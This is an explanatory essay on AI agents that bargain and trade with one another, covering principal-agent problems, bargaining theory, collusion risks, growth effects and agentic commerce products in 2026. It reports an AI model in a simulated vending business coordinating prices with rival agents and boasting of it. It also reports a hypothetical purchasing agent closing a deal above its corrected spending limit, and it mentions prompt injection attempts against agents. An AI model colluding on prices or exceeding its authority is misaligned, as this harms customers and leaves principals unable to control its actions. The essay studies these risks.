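# AI agents that deal with each other: growth, bargaining and the risk of collusion

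## Agents, principals, bargaining and collusion: the basic terms

An AI agent is a software system that takes actions, such as searching, making offers or paying, towards a goal that someone has set. Many newer agents use a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text, to produce language and make decisions. Some agents shop for consumers, while others answer customers or set prices for firms. As both kinds spread, agents will more often deal with each other. Economists see promise in this because software can cut transaction costs, which are the time and money spent finding a partner, agreeing terms and enforcing the deal. They also worry that the agents of rival sellers could end up keeping prices high together.

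Most of the vocabulary for discussing this is older than AI. It comes from the economics of delegation, bargaining and cartels.

### Acting for someone else

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, distinguish agents by a loop in which the system plans a step, acts, observes the result and repeats. A chatbot that answers one question and stops is therefore not an agent. The LLM only turns text into more text. Software around it carries out the model's output, for instance by submitting a search or a payment, and feeds the result back in. An agent looking for a second-hand desk can therefore discover that the best one has been sold, widen its search and message another seller without anyone directing each step. Its owner steers it mainly through a prompt, the written instructions it starts from.

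An agent doesn't need an LLM. Chess engines and self-driving cars run loops too, and some of the best-known evidence on pricing comes from much simpler software. Reid and colleagues use words like "negotiate" and "collude" for patterns of output that would count as negotiating or colluding if a person produced them. That is the sensible way to read these words, and it doesn't imply a mind behind the behaviour.

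An agent's principal is the person or firm it acts for. Estate agents and lawyers have principals too. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) define AI agents partly as software that pursues goals for human principals. They include search, negotiation and buying among the tasks these agents do.

An agent-to-agent transaction is a deal in which AI agents represent both sides. What an agent can ask for depends on who or what it is dealing with. Suppose a traveller sends an agent to book a hotel room. If the agent fills in the form on the hotel's website as a person would, it can only ask for what the form has a field for. It can't offer to arrive at two in the morning and leave by nine for half the price. If the hotel runs an agent too, the traveller's agent can make that offer in plain language and may get a counter-offer.

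Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, suggest that dealing between AI agents might move trade away from a common market price and towards one-to-one bargaining, where the outcome depends on bargaining power. They ask whose bots would be better, and whether people with more money, data and skill would have the stronger negotiators.

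### When the agent and its principal come apart

Anyone who delegates a task faces the principal-agent problem. The principal can't fully watch or control the agent, and the agent may do something the principal would not have chosen.

With AI agents, one cause is that the agent simply misreads what the principal wants. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare the designer's instructions to an incomplete contract, because a prompt can't list every preference, just as a contract can't cover every eventuality. Someone who asks for the cheapest flight to Rome probably doesn't want to spend two nights in airports on the way, but hasn't said so. A human assistant would fill the gap using common sense and some concern for keeping their job. Reid and colleagues point out that an AI agent has no automatic access to an organisation's standards of conduct and faces no real consequences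 for breaking them.

They give a hypothetical case in which the gap comes from timing. A company authorises its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. Days into the negotiation, someone notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's system. The agent checked its authority only once, at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. The company can't reverse the deal by itself, because the supplier is now a party to it.

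Mistakes of this sort need not disturb the wider market. Hadfield and Koh argue that prices will still reflect what people want if each buyer is small and the agents' errors are independent and unbiased. This no longer holds if many agents favour the same marketplace.

The other cause is divided loyalty. Most people will use an agent built by a company, and the interests of developers, platforms and advertisers may shape what it does. Stocker and Lehr call these parties "shadow principals". A shopping agent whose developer earns commission from one retailer might rank that retailer first, and the user would be unlikely to notice. Stocker and Lehr argue by analogy with search engines and social media, where this conflict of interest is familiar, and do not measure how shopping agents behave.

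Outsiders can also interfere through prompt injection, which means planting text in a message or page to make another party's agent follow unauthorised instructions. Reid and colleagues report that Riegler and Gautam documented 506 attempts in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents.

### One bargain in numbers

In the earlier example of the second-hand desk, the seller will accept no less than $40 and the buyer will pay no more than $70. These limits are their reservation prices. Any price between the two leaves both sides better off than walking away.

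The difference, $30, is the gains from trade. At a price of *p* dollars the buyer gains 70 − *p* and the seller gains *p* − 40, which always add up to 30. At $55 each side gains $15. At $65 the seller gains $25 and the buyer $5. Haggling over the price only divides the $30, and if the two sides fail to agree, all of it is lost. An experiment on negotiating agents can therefore measure both how often they reach a deal and how they split the gains. An agent that bargains hard may get a larger share of the gains when it makes a deal but reach fewer deals.

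When two competent negotiators miss a deal that would suit both, it is usually because neither knows the other's reservation price. Suppose the seller's agent can accept no less than $40 for a desk and can make one take-it-or-leave-it offer. The buyer's limit is equally likely to be $50 or $70. Asking $50 guarantees a sale and a gain of $10. Asking $70 brings a gain of $30 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of $15, so $70 is the better price to ask. But if the buyer's limit is $50, the desk goes unsold, even though both sides would have gained from a sale at $45.

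Nobody in that example made a mistake. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) stress in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that failures involving hidden values come from incentives, not a lack of ability, so more capable AI may not remove them by default. Announcing one's limit doesn't help much either, since a buyer with a limit of $70 gains by claiming it is $50. Game theorists call claims that can be made without penalty cheap talk.

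A principal often does better by sending a negotiator who is less eager for a deal than the principal is. Hadfield and Koh trace this idea to the economist Thomas Schelling. It is hard to find a human with the right degree of stubbornness, but an AI agent can, at least in theory, be designed to have it. The seller could tell its agent to refuse anything under $60, which secures at least $20 of the $30 if the buyer gives way. But if the buyer tells its own agent never to go above $50, the two agents can't reach a deal.

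### Rival sellers and the competitive benchmark

A buyer bargains with a seller, whereas sellers collude with each other. To recognise collusion, one needs some idea of what prices would be without it.

Economists usually start from the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one for each participant, in which nobody could do better by changing only their own choice. It need not be good for anyone.

The competitive benchmark is the price at which no seller gains by changing its own price in a single round, and a price above it is supracompetitive. Suppose two shops each charge $150 for the same new desk. Either could drop to $145 and take many of the other's customers, so $150 is above the benchmark, and so is $145 for the same reason. The shops reach the benchmark when a further cut would cost either of them more than it brings in. That price is close to what the shops themselves pay if the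 desks are identical and customers see both prices, and somewhat higher if some customers prefer one shop for its location or service.

Real shops reprice repeatedly. If each expects the other to match today's cut tomorrow, undercutting gains very little, and both may keep their price at $150 without any promise to do so. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) notes that, under some conditions in repeated games, collusion is an equilibrium among self-interested agents.

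Collusion is explicit when rivals agree, by communicating, to limit competition. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) cites a simulated vending business run by Andon Labs, in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common price levels to rival agents and later wrote that "my pricing coordination worked". A human manager who sent those messages to real competitors could face legal action.

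Collusion is tacit when rivals limit competition without an agreement, because each expects the others to retaliate if it undercuts them. Reid and colleagues describe how this could happen in an online marketplace that bans price-fixing. Several sellers each tell an agent to maximise profit margins. Over many price adjustments, each agent's data show that competitors match price cuts and often follow price rises. Prices settle well above the competitive level, even though the sellers' messages to each other contain no evidence of an agreement.

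The line between the two is less clear for software than for people. Agents could signal to each other through the size or timing of a bid, and it is hard to say whether that counts as communicating. It may also be unclear whether the law covers it, since Hammond and colleagues warn that existing rules may not cover every form of AI collusion. A strange price does not prove collusion by itself. They describe two simple pricing bots on Amazon that reacted to each other in 2011 until both were asking $24 million for a biology textbook. That looks more like two bad pricing rules interacting than collusion, because a seller earns nothing from a price nobody pays.

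### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of multi-agent systems by whether the agents share a goal and whether cooperation between them is desirable.

Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate despite having the same goal. Drivers can keep left or keep right, for example, but everyone on a road has to choose the same side. One experiment paired a language model trained on American rules for making way for emergency vehicles with another trained on Indian rules. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. In a market, agents may miscoordinate because they interpret the word "deadline" differently. A buyer's agent may take it to mean the day the goods arrive, and the supplier's agent the day they leave the warehouse. Both sides want the order to go smoothly, but neither agent detects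 a problem until the delivery is late.

They use "conflict" broadly, to mean any case where agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them and worse for no one. The unsold desk is a conflict in this sense. Another example they give is an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. This is handy for one diner, but if everyone's assistant did it, restaurants would be half empty despite being fully booked.

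Collusion is unwanted cooperation, and markets are the standard case. German petrol stations began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017. Reid and colleagues, citing the published study by Assad and colleagues (2024), report that margins rose by roughly 36% in local markets with two or three sellers. The software was not LLM-based, and higher margins are indirect evidence of how it behaved, but tacit collusion would produce this pattern.

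The same abilities can make coordination useful in one of these settings and harmful in another. An agent that can predict how its counterpart will respond, keep track of past offers and answer a concession with a concession is well equipped to find a price for the desk between $40 and $70. If the agents of two competing shops have these abilities, each can work out that the other will match a price cut, and so has less reason to make one. This can harm the shops' customers because no agent represents them in the pricing, whereas everyone with a stake in the desk has an agent in the negotiation. The effect of coordination between rivals also depends on its subject. Customers benefit if delivery firms' agents all use "delivery" to mean the same thing, but they pay more if the agents all settle on the same high delivery fee.

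Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as agents get better at communicating and modelling one another, but warn that greater capability may make conflict and collusion worse. Collusion can also occur without any principal-agent problem. An agent that is told to maximise profit and settles into high prices alongside its rivals has done what its principal asked. Customers pay the higher prices, so the firm, which is best placed to inspect the agent, has little reason to do so.

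## Why agents dealing with agents could speed adoption and growth

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist, when an entrepreneur could in principle hire each worker and buy each part on the open market as needed. He answered that using a market has transaction costs, and that when these are too high a firm does the work itself. *The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to AI agents. Much of the cost of using a market is human labour that software might soon do very cheaply. If so, firms would buy more of what they now make themselves, and people would make trades that they don't bother with today.

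### Trades that were not worth the trouble

In the earlier example of the second-hand desk, the seller will accept $40 and the buyer will pay $70, so a deal would create $30 of gains. If searching and haggling would take each of them an hour, and each values an hour at $25, the deal would cost them $50 in time, and they would sensibly not bother. If their agents can do the same work for $4 in total, the deal goes ahead and leaves $26 to share.

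A sofa with $200 of gains from trade would have been sold anyway, so agents save its buyer and seller $46 but create no new trade. Shahidi and colleagues suspect that the larger effect will come from things nobody would otherwise have attempted, such as trading the desk. LaMontagne, in *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets*, gives comparing insurance policies and negotiating a lease as examples. Many people don't try to do either, even though they know they could probably get a better deal.

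Agents also change bargaining because they can persist longer than people. People settle partly because they are tired of haggling, whereas an agent's main cost is computing. It could ask forty landlords about a summer rental eighteen months ahead and keep asking. Shahidi and colleagues see the clearest benefit to consumers where firms profit from confusion, as with phone contracts that don't match how much the customer uses the phone. An agent could read the whole tariff and last year's bills and find a contract that fits, so the firm would make much less profit from that customer.

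They also argue that agents could make better market rules practical, such as deferred acceptance, a procedure for matching people to jobs. Applicants apply to their first choice, each employer provisionally keeps the best applicants so far, and those it rejects apply to their next choice. At the end, no applicant and employer would both prefer each other to the matches they got. But everyone needs a ranked list, and hardly anyone wants to rank a thousand jobs. In a study by Rusak, Manning and Horton, crowd workers described in a few sentences the tasks they liked. A language model used those descriptions to rank many tasks, and its rankings were more accurate than people's own rankings of fewer tasks. Small online jobs are an easy case, though, because a bad match wastes only half an hour and a few sentences may cover most of what a person cares about.

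### Why one side's agents make the other side's more useful

As with the hotel booking, an agent can strike an unusual bargain only with another agent. So a shopper's agent is more valuable when more shops have agents, and vice versa.

This makes for a slow start. If one shopper in ten and one shop in ten have agents, and having an agent has nothing to do with who trades with whom, both sides have one in only 1% of dealings. The share rises to 25% when half of each group have agents, and to 81% when nine in ten do. Agents that click through ordinary websites may help early on, because they are of some use even if no shop has an agent.

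The pressure to adopt agents can be stronger between firms. A supplier of machine parts may see no need for an agent until its largest customer starts sending out requests for quotes at midnight and ordering from whoever answers first. The supplier then loses orders, and once it adopts an agent, its competitors have the same problem. Hadfield and Koh compare agents to networked goods, whose value to one buyer depends on what other buyers have chosen, and suggest that agents of the same type may work better together. That would speed up adoption further, but it would also give a lot of power to the company whose agent everyone's partners already use.

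Fast adoption of this kind doesn't prove that agents create much value, because firms may be buying them in self-defence. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect pressure towards "high-frequency negotiation", by analogy with high-frequency share trading, as people look for ever faster and more capable agents to get them the best terms. They cite early work in which the more capable assistant tended to win the better deal. Suppose a better agent costs the desk's buyer $5 more and gets $8 off the price, leaving the buyer $3 ahead. The seller then spends $5 on a better agent too and gets the $8 back. The price is back where it started, and $10 of the $26 the two had to share has gone on computing. Tomašev and colleagues allow that the extra computing could help the parties find terms that suit both. Some of it may do that, but when only the price is at issue,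 no change in terms can benefit both.

### Open networks, closed platforms and the size of firms

The strength of these network effects depends on whether agents can reach each other. On an open network, any agent could approach any other, much as any browser can open any public website. That gives agents the largest choice of partners, but it requires common technical standards and a way to tell honest agents from fraudulent ones. The owner of a closed platform decides which agents to admit. It can vet them and settle disputes, but it can also charge for access and keep competitors out.

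Shahidi and colleagues see the same divide in who supplies the agent. A "bring-your-own" agent belongs to the user and carries their preferences from site to site. A "bowling-shoe" agent comes from the platform, like the shoes one borrows at a bowling alley. The borrowed agent is easy to use and has better access to the platform's data, but it may steer the user towards what suits the platform, and it won't mention that a rival sells the same thing for less. A platform that allows outside agents doesn't have to pay to run them, but it loses the chance to steer the user. LaMontagne reports that in March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the AI company Perplexity from using its shopping agent on Amazon. Shahidi told her that either arrangement is technically feasible, and that firms and regulators will choose between them by deciding which agents get access.

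Tomašev and colleagues worry more about how trouble spreads than about who owns the agents. They call the markets where agents trade a "sandbox economy" and ask how permeable its boundary is, meaning how easily events on one side affect the other. Without deliberate design, they expect the agent economy to be vast and its boundary very permeable, so a crash among agents could hurt people who never used one. They consider giving agents a separate currency, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money. They also suggest auctioning shared resources, with every user's agent given the same amount to spend so that wealth doesn't decide who wins.

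This conflicts with the Coasean argument, which treats every barrier as harmful because it prevents trades such as the sale of somebody's desk. Tomašev and colleagues think some friction is worth having. They accept that a completely sealed-off agent economy would be useless, so the dispute is over how much friction to have, and in which markets. It seems reasonable to want more of it in electricity trading than in furniture sales.

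Hadfield and Koh raise another complication for Coase's argument. Agents could make it cheaper to buy from outsiders, which favours smaller firms, but also to coordinate work inside a firm, which favours larger ones. Agents can pass information to each other almost instantly, and a firm can copy what one agent has learned to all its others. In a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh, falling costs of organisation shift an economy quite suddenly from many specialised firms to a few large ones that operate across many industries. If the effect favouring larger firms dominates, cheap agents could lead to fewer transactions between firms.

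### Faster adoption, higher output and faster growth

Agents could spread quickly without permanently raising the economy's growth rate. Suppose output normally grows by 2% a year, and cheaper trading eventually makes it 5% higher than it would otherwise have been. If the change takes five years, growth runs at about 3% in those years and then returns to 2%, but output stays 5% higher. If growth instead rose permanently to 2.5%, output would be about 5% higher after ten years and about 28% higher after fifty, and the gap would keep widening.

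The network effects suggest that agents dealing with agents could speed adoption, though closed platforms could hold it back. Coase's reasoning supports a higher level of output but gives little reason to expect permanently faster growth, because transaction costs can't fall below zero. Once haggling over the desk costs $4, further improvements can save at most another $4.

Measured output could rise by less than people benefit. The desk already exists, so selling it adds almost nothing to measured output, although two people are $26 better off. Official statistics also don't count the unpaid hours of haggling that agents save. Output rises when easier dealing leads someone to produce more, such as when a workshop accepts an order for twelve brackets that it would once have turned down because preparing the quote took longer than cutting the metal.

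Shahidi and colleagues do describe effects that would build up over time, perhaps for years. If agents send customers to better products, producers learn more clearly what people want and have more reason to spend on quality and less on persuasion. Their argument is still about using resources better, and they don't cover the cost of producing goods. Hadfield and Koh leave growth to other economists, apart from noting that some models predict explosive growth if AI speeds up research and the returns to research don't fall steeply.

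Trade between agents would probably also have to work through research to have a lasting effect on growth. Tomašev and colleagues imagine scientific agents that pay each other for data or instrument time, far faster than grant committees can move money. If that made discovery persistently faster, growth could stay higher. However, they offer this only as a scenario and don't estimate the size of the effect.

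### Cheap messages and full inboxes

Making contact easier benefits the sender, but someone has to deal with each message.

Suppose a job is worth $2,000 to an applicant who has a one in a thousand chance of getting it, so applying is worth $2 on average. They won't apply if a decent application takes $15 of their time, but they will if an agent can write it for ten cents. If the employer spends $3 assessing each application, though, the application leaves the two of them worse off combined, and part of the applicant's $2 is only the chance of displacing someone else. Applying still makes sense for each applicant, so the employer gets more applications than it can handle.

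This has already begun. Shahidi and colleagues cite press reports of firms receiving several times as many applications as in earlier years. They also cite research by Wiles and Horton on how customised cover letters that take little effort to write make it harder for employers to choose well. Most of these applications came from people using AI to write, so they are only indirect evidence about agents that act alone, but the incentive is the same.

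An employer could respond with an agent that screens applications for a few cents each. That would take care of the reading, but the employer would still lose evidence of interest that applications used to provide, since somebody who had spent an evening on a cover letter probably wanted the job. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to make some actions costly again. The internet company Cloudflare already lets website owners charge automated visitors for access. A $3 application fee would stop the hopeless application in the example by raising its cost to $3.10, more than the $2 it is worth. The fee would also deter some good candidates with little money, and it would deliberately restore part of the transaction cost that agents had removed.

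### Waiting for a person

Agents can also cause congestion on their own side by producing more decisions than their principals have time to approve. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) studied staff at the company that makes Claude. By August, agents in interactive use were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Code per person and sales per representative both rose, but the study identifies human attention as the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents wrote.

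Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that waiting for human input took up 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions. During the study, the share of employees' interactive sessions spent managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. The median employee also spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, though some of the increase came from the company's growth and from hiring in non-technical roles.

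The 80% figure is less dramatic than it looks. Idle software costs very little, and Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. The study also covers office work inside one unusual company, which sells the product in question, rather than bargaining between strangers. The burden of the approval itself does carry over to trade.

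If the buyer and seller in the desk example each spend twelve minutes checking the terms before their agents close, that time costs $5 each at $25 an hour. The gain falls from $26 to $16, so the sale still makes sense. A lamp sale with only $12 of gains would be worth making at an agent cost of $4, but not with another $10 of human time. Approval is therefore most likely to rule out small trades, which the Coasean argument relies on for new activity. It also limits speed. If twelve minutes of checking replaces an hour of haggling, each person can handle five times as many deals, and faster agents won't raise that number.

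People could approve a policy once, such as a spending limit and a list of acceptable sellers, and leave each small deal to the agent. Tomašev and colleagues think something like this is unavoidable, because agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant and nobody can oversee them in real time. People would then focus on writing good limits. That is sensible for buying lamps, but for server hardware a limit that is wrong or out of date can be expensive, as in the earlier example of the purchasing agent.

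### Whether prices would still carry information

Friedrich Hayek argued that prices let people act on knowledge they don't have. A carpenter who sees the price of oak rise uses less of it, without needing to know whether a storm or a new fashion for oak floors caused the increase. Critics of agent-run markets worry that prices there would convey such knowledge less well.

If many buyers used copies of the same model, their errors would no longer be independent, and a slight bias against oak in that model could lower the price of oak even though nobody's taste had changed. Hadfield and Koh point to the "flash crash" of 2010, when US shares lost about $1 trillion in value in fifteen minutes and automated trading probably made the fall worse. Shares are an extreme case. Their prices move faster than furniture prices because every trader sees the same price and can act on it within a fraction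 of a second.

Private bargaining raises a different problem, because if agents negotiate a separate, confidential price for every desk, outsiders can no longer look up what desks sell for. Agents could pool what they learn, but a buyer who got a bargain has little desire to publish the price, and sellers who share their prices with each other may be close to forming a cartel.

An experiment by Imas and Krishnan suggests how much trade between agents depends on market institutions. Each LLM agent started with one good, wanted a different one, and could take one action per round. Barter worked with only a couple of agents, but with eight to twelve, fewer than half of the trades went through, because an agent had to find someone who both owned what it wanted and wanted what it owned. Adding a central planner helped slightly. Letting agents issue IOUs didn't help much either, and no IOU came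 to be used as money, even though the models could explain in conversation why money would be useful. When the experimenters added money and an exchange where agents could post bids and offers, every trade succeeded.

So easy communication did not replace a shared means of payment and a common place to trade. The experiment is weaker evidence about Hayek's point than it may seem, because prices stayed fixed in the eight-agent run with the exchange, so agents used prices but didn't discover them. Agents were also limited to one action per round, so they couldn't do the tireless searching they are supposed to be good at.

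The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't show that agents must make prices worse. Human shoppers also follow fashions and make correlated mistakes. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Dai and Koh in which an agent's departures from its user's preferences lower market prices, which can leave consumers better off even after accounting for the agent's mistakes. The history of the internet gives both sides reason to be cautious. Shahidi and colleagues recall that many economists expected online comparison to eliminate price differences between sellers. It didn't, partly because products differ and partly because sellers found new ways to make their prices hard to compare.

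### Deals that cheap haggling can't rescue

Even if messages are free, nobody has to approve anything and the agents make no mistakes, some worthwhile trades will still fail, because each side has a reason to hide its reservation price.

In 1983, the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a limit on bargaining when a buyer and a seller each know their own value for an object but not the other's, and the ranges of possible values overlap. No auction, negotiation or other procedure, however long, can produce a trade every time the buyer values the object more than the seller does, if both sides take part voluntarily and act in their own interests, and nobody outside puts in money.

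In the standard example, the buyer's value *v* and the seller's value *c* are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of each other. If every worthwhile trade happened, the average gain per pair would be 1/6, counting pairs with nothing to gain as zero.

A buyer can always pretend to value the object a little less in the hope of a lower price. To make honesty worthwhile, the procedure must let the buyer's expected gain rise with *v* at a rate equal to the probability of trading. If every worthwhile trade happens, a buyer with value *v* trades whenever *c* is lower, which has probability *v*. The buyer's expected gain must then be at least *v*²/2, which averages 1/6 across all possible buyers. By the same reasoning, the seller's expected gain must also average at least 1/6. Together they must gain at least 1/3 on average, but trade yields only 1/6, so the procedure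 would need a subsidy.

Without one, the best procedure allows a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. Write *d* for the difference *v* − *c*, which has density 1 − *d* when it is positive. The expected gain is the integral of *d*(1 − *d*) from 1/4 to 1, which is 9/64. Each side must now expect to gain 9/128 to be honest, and these two amounts add up to exactly the expected gain. Since 9/64 is 27/32 of 1/6, about 84% of the possible gains survive. The lost trades are those with the smallest gains, but they make up 7/16 of all the trades worth making.

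A simple rule can reach this maximum. Both sides name a price in secret, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. With values from $0 to $100, there is an equilibrium in which a buyer who values a lamp at $60 offers about $48 and a seller who values it at $45 asks for $55, because each shades their price by as much as is in their interest. They don't trade, although a sale would have created $15 of gains.

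The theorem doesn't depend on the cost of haggling, so cutting that cost from $50 to $4 doesn't reduce this loss. The 84% figure is specific to the uniform example. Agents could reduce the loss indirectly by making it easier to search, which brings more buyers and sellers into the same market. The loss shrinks when many of them compete, because a seller who asks too much loses the sale to another. Hadfield and Koh also discuss agents that can read each other's source code before they deal. If a seller's agent could inspect the buyer's instructions, the buyer's limit would no longer be hidden, but a buyer who is willing to pay $70 for a desk has good reason to keep those instructions private.

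## How far agent-led buying and negotiating had got by late 2026

Most shopping agents that people could use in late 2026 bought from ordinary shops at the listed price, and users usually approved each purchase first. A few large companies had software that negotiated with suppliers. Deals with an AI agent on each side were still mostly pilots and demonstrations.

*AI agents could make Big Tech bigger* (von Thun, 2026) names six consumer agents: Meta's Muse, OpenAI's dots, Anthropic's Duet, SpaceX's Grok Bot, Google's Gemini Spark and Microsoft's Copilot. Von Thun writes that such agents went from struggling to open links to buying products and making reservations in a very short time.

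### One purchase with ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI released ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026 so that dots could pay for things. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, but at first only adults in the US with a Pro subscription and an eligible card could use the wallet.

Suppose one of them has saved a card and asks a dot for a desk lamp under $40. The dot finds one for $34. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Lets AI Agents Make Purchases* (2026), the user then sees the shop, the item, the total and the card, and must approve the purchase with Face ID, a fingerprint or a similar check before it goes through.

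After the approval, the card network issues a payment token, a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date that works at the shop's normal checkout. The charge goes to the real card, but neither the dot nor the shop sees that card's number. The user still has to wait for the shop to confirm the order, because approving a payment doesn't guarantee that the lamp is in stock.

Each approval also creates a record of what the user authorised, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*. If a user approves one lamp and ten arrive, the record should show that the user approved only one. That could matter a good deal when a bank holds customers responsible for what their agents do, as Wells Fargo does, according to PYMNTS's *Startups Raise $515 Million to Build AI Agents Their Own Internet*.

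A dot never receives the card number, so prompt injection, such as text hidden on a product page, can't make it reveal the number. The hidden text could still push the dot towards a worse lamp, and the approval screen wouldn't help much, because the user sees only the lamp the dot chose.

The wallet saves its user some searching and typing, but a dot still has to wait for its owner to approve each purchase. OpenAI expects people eventually to approve purchases in advance, within a spending limit, product category or time period they set.

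This was OpenAI's second attempt at a shopping feature. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI retired the first, Instant Checkout, in March 2026. It made errors, and few merchants adopted it because OpenAI charged them a fee. OpenAI takes no cut from wallet purchases for now, and the tokens work with shops' existing checkouts. A shop therefore doesn't have to build a new checkout to sell the lamp, though it does have to give the dot access.

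### Which shops let agents in

Some shops turn agents away by accident. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026) points out that retailers that tuned their defences to stop automated checkout now have to tell wanted bots from unwanted ones. Their fraud filters may decline purchases that both the customer and the shop want.

OpenAI asks shops to recognise Web Bot Auth, a method in which an agent signs its requests and the website verifies the signature. The signature can show that a request really comes from the agent, but not that the agent's owner wants the purchase. The shop's fraud system may still refuse the payment, and OpenAI is working with fraud-prevention and payment companies to reduce such refusals.

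Walmart, which already sells through Muse, ChatGPT and Gemini, announced on 21 October that each agent would get its own profile on a customer's account, so the customer could see its purchases separately. By default, the customer approves every order. Customers can also let an agent spend up to a limit, such as $50, $100 or $200, though Walmart may still ask for approval below it. With a $50 limit, the agent could buy the $34 lamp while the customer was asleep.

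Walmart's rules also forbid agents to handle card details or change the payment method, and Walmart says it will block agents that break them. It promises that agents will see the same prices as people. This matters because a shop that can recognise an agent could charge it more.

Amazon, by contrast, blocked purchases through Muse in September and told users that the unauthorised agent's continued access broke its terms. It said it had asked Meta to exclude its shop, and that apps buying for customers should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part. Delta and United also ban purchases by agents (Engadget, *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT*, 2026).

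It is fair to ask for openness, but Amazon's advertising revenue is also at stake, because a shopper who sends an agent may never see a sponsored listing. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) puts that revenue at $20 billion in the third quarter.

Suppose Amazon earns $9 on an order when the customer browses the site and $6 when an agent places it. If Amazon blocks the agent, four in five customers come to the site themselves, so Amazon earns an average of $7.20 per customer, which is more than it would earn by letting the agent in. But suppose the agent saves each customer $5 worth of time. With an access fee of $2 per order, Amazon would earn $8 and the customer would still be $3 better off. If the companies can't agree on such a fee, they miss a deal that would benefit everyone, as the buyer and seller of the desk did. Hammond and colleagues would call this a conflict. A fee wouldn't settle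 Amazon's complaint about agents that don't identify themselves, but signed requests might.

von Thun is less inclined to see a failed negotiation here. He argues that large platforms restrict rival agents while bundling their own with services people already use, as Google does with Gemini on Android. He also expects people to find it much harder to leave an agent than a chatbot once it knows their tastes and has access to their bank and calendar. On that view, a platform might refuse even a generous access fee today, because keeping rivals out now could be worth more later.

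The courts haven't settled how far a shop may go in blocking AI agents. On 4 August, an appeals court set aside the March order that had kept Perplexity's agent off Amazon, reasoning that when an agent acts on a user's instructions, the user is the one accessing Amazon's computers (Candelon, Andres and Manchon, 2026, *AI agents are deciding who captures the value*). The underlying case continues.

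### What the protocols do

A protocol is a set of rules for the messages that programs exchange. Connecting six agents to 1,000 shops would take 6,000 links if every pair needed its own, but only 1,006 if each agent and shop built one connection to a shared protocol.

One purchase can involve several protocols. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic launched in November 2024, gives AI models a standard way to connect to outside tools and data. An agent could use it to check a shop's stock system for a lamp without reading the web page as a person would. Walmart has announced an agent gateway based on the protocol.

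Google's Universal Commerce Protocol gives agents, shops and payment companies a common way to complete an order. On 4 November Google began using it in Canada to let people buy inside its Gemini app and the AI mode of its search engine. The customer pays with Google Pay, and the shop remains the seller.

The bank that issued the card also needs to know whether the buyer really sent the agent. Mastercard has two products for this, according to The Paypers' (2026) account of the company's third-quarter earnings call. Agent Pay replaces the card number with a token and verifies that the buyer has authorised the agent, and both the shop and the bank know that an agent is involved. With Verifiable Intent, the payment also carries a record of what the buyer intended. If someone asked for one lamp and the agent ordered ten, the mismatch should be easy to find.

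These protocols would fit together quite well if each job had only one, but OpenAI and the payment company Stripe have their own Agentic Commerce Protocol, which does much the same job as Google's. Payment methods differ too. Muse pays with a single-use card number generated by a Stripe service, while Mastercard wants full tokenisation and doesn't support single-use numbers as a solution. Mastercard's chief executive, Michael Miebach, called the current arrangements a patchwork. *The protocol proliferation problem* (Branscombe, 2026) treats the growing number of standards as a problem in itself for companies.

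Firms can end up with competing protocols even though a common standard would help them all. In a hypothetical case, two companies each have their own protocol. If both back the same one, the company that wrote it gains $6 million and the other gains $4 million. If each sticks to its own, both gain only $2 million. Each company would do better to adopt the other's protocol than to let the split continue, but it would do better still if the other company switched, so both may wait. Meanwhile, each shop has to support both protocols or lose the customers whose agents use the one it doesn't support.

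In November 2026, PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* reported that rival AI companies were writing protocols together and considered it essential that agents could communicate with each other. The Decoder describes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft working on open standards through the Agentic AI Foundation, which launched in December 2025 and took in the Model Context Protocol. OpenAI said the foundation was needed partly to avoid "incompatible silos". The companies can share a message format and still compete over whose agent is better. As the earlier discussion of network effects suggests, each agent is worth more when it can reach more shops.

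Payment rules may be harder to share. According to PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026), Visa and Mastercard are competing to own the rules on who may give an agent permission to pay. The owner of such rules can charge for their use, and Mastercard has told investors that it sees room to charge for payments by agents.

### Software that negotiates with suppliers

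Shopping agents mostly accept the listed price. So far, software negotiates real deals mainly in corporate purchasing. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI to negotiate more binding supplier contracts than any human team could handle.

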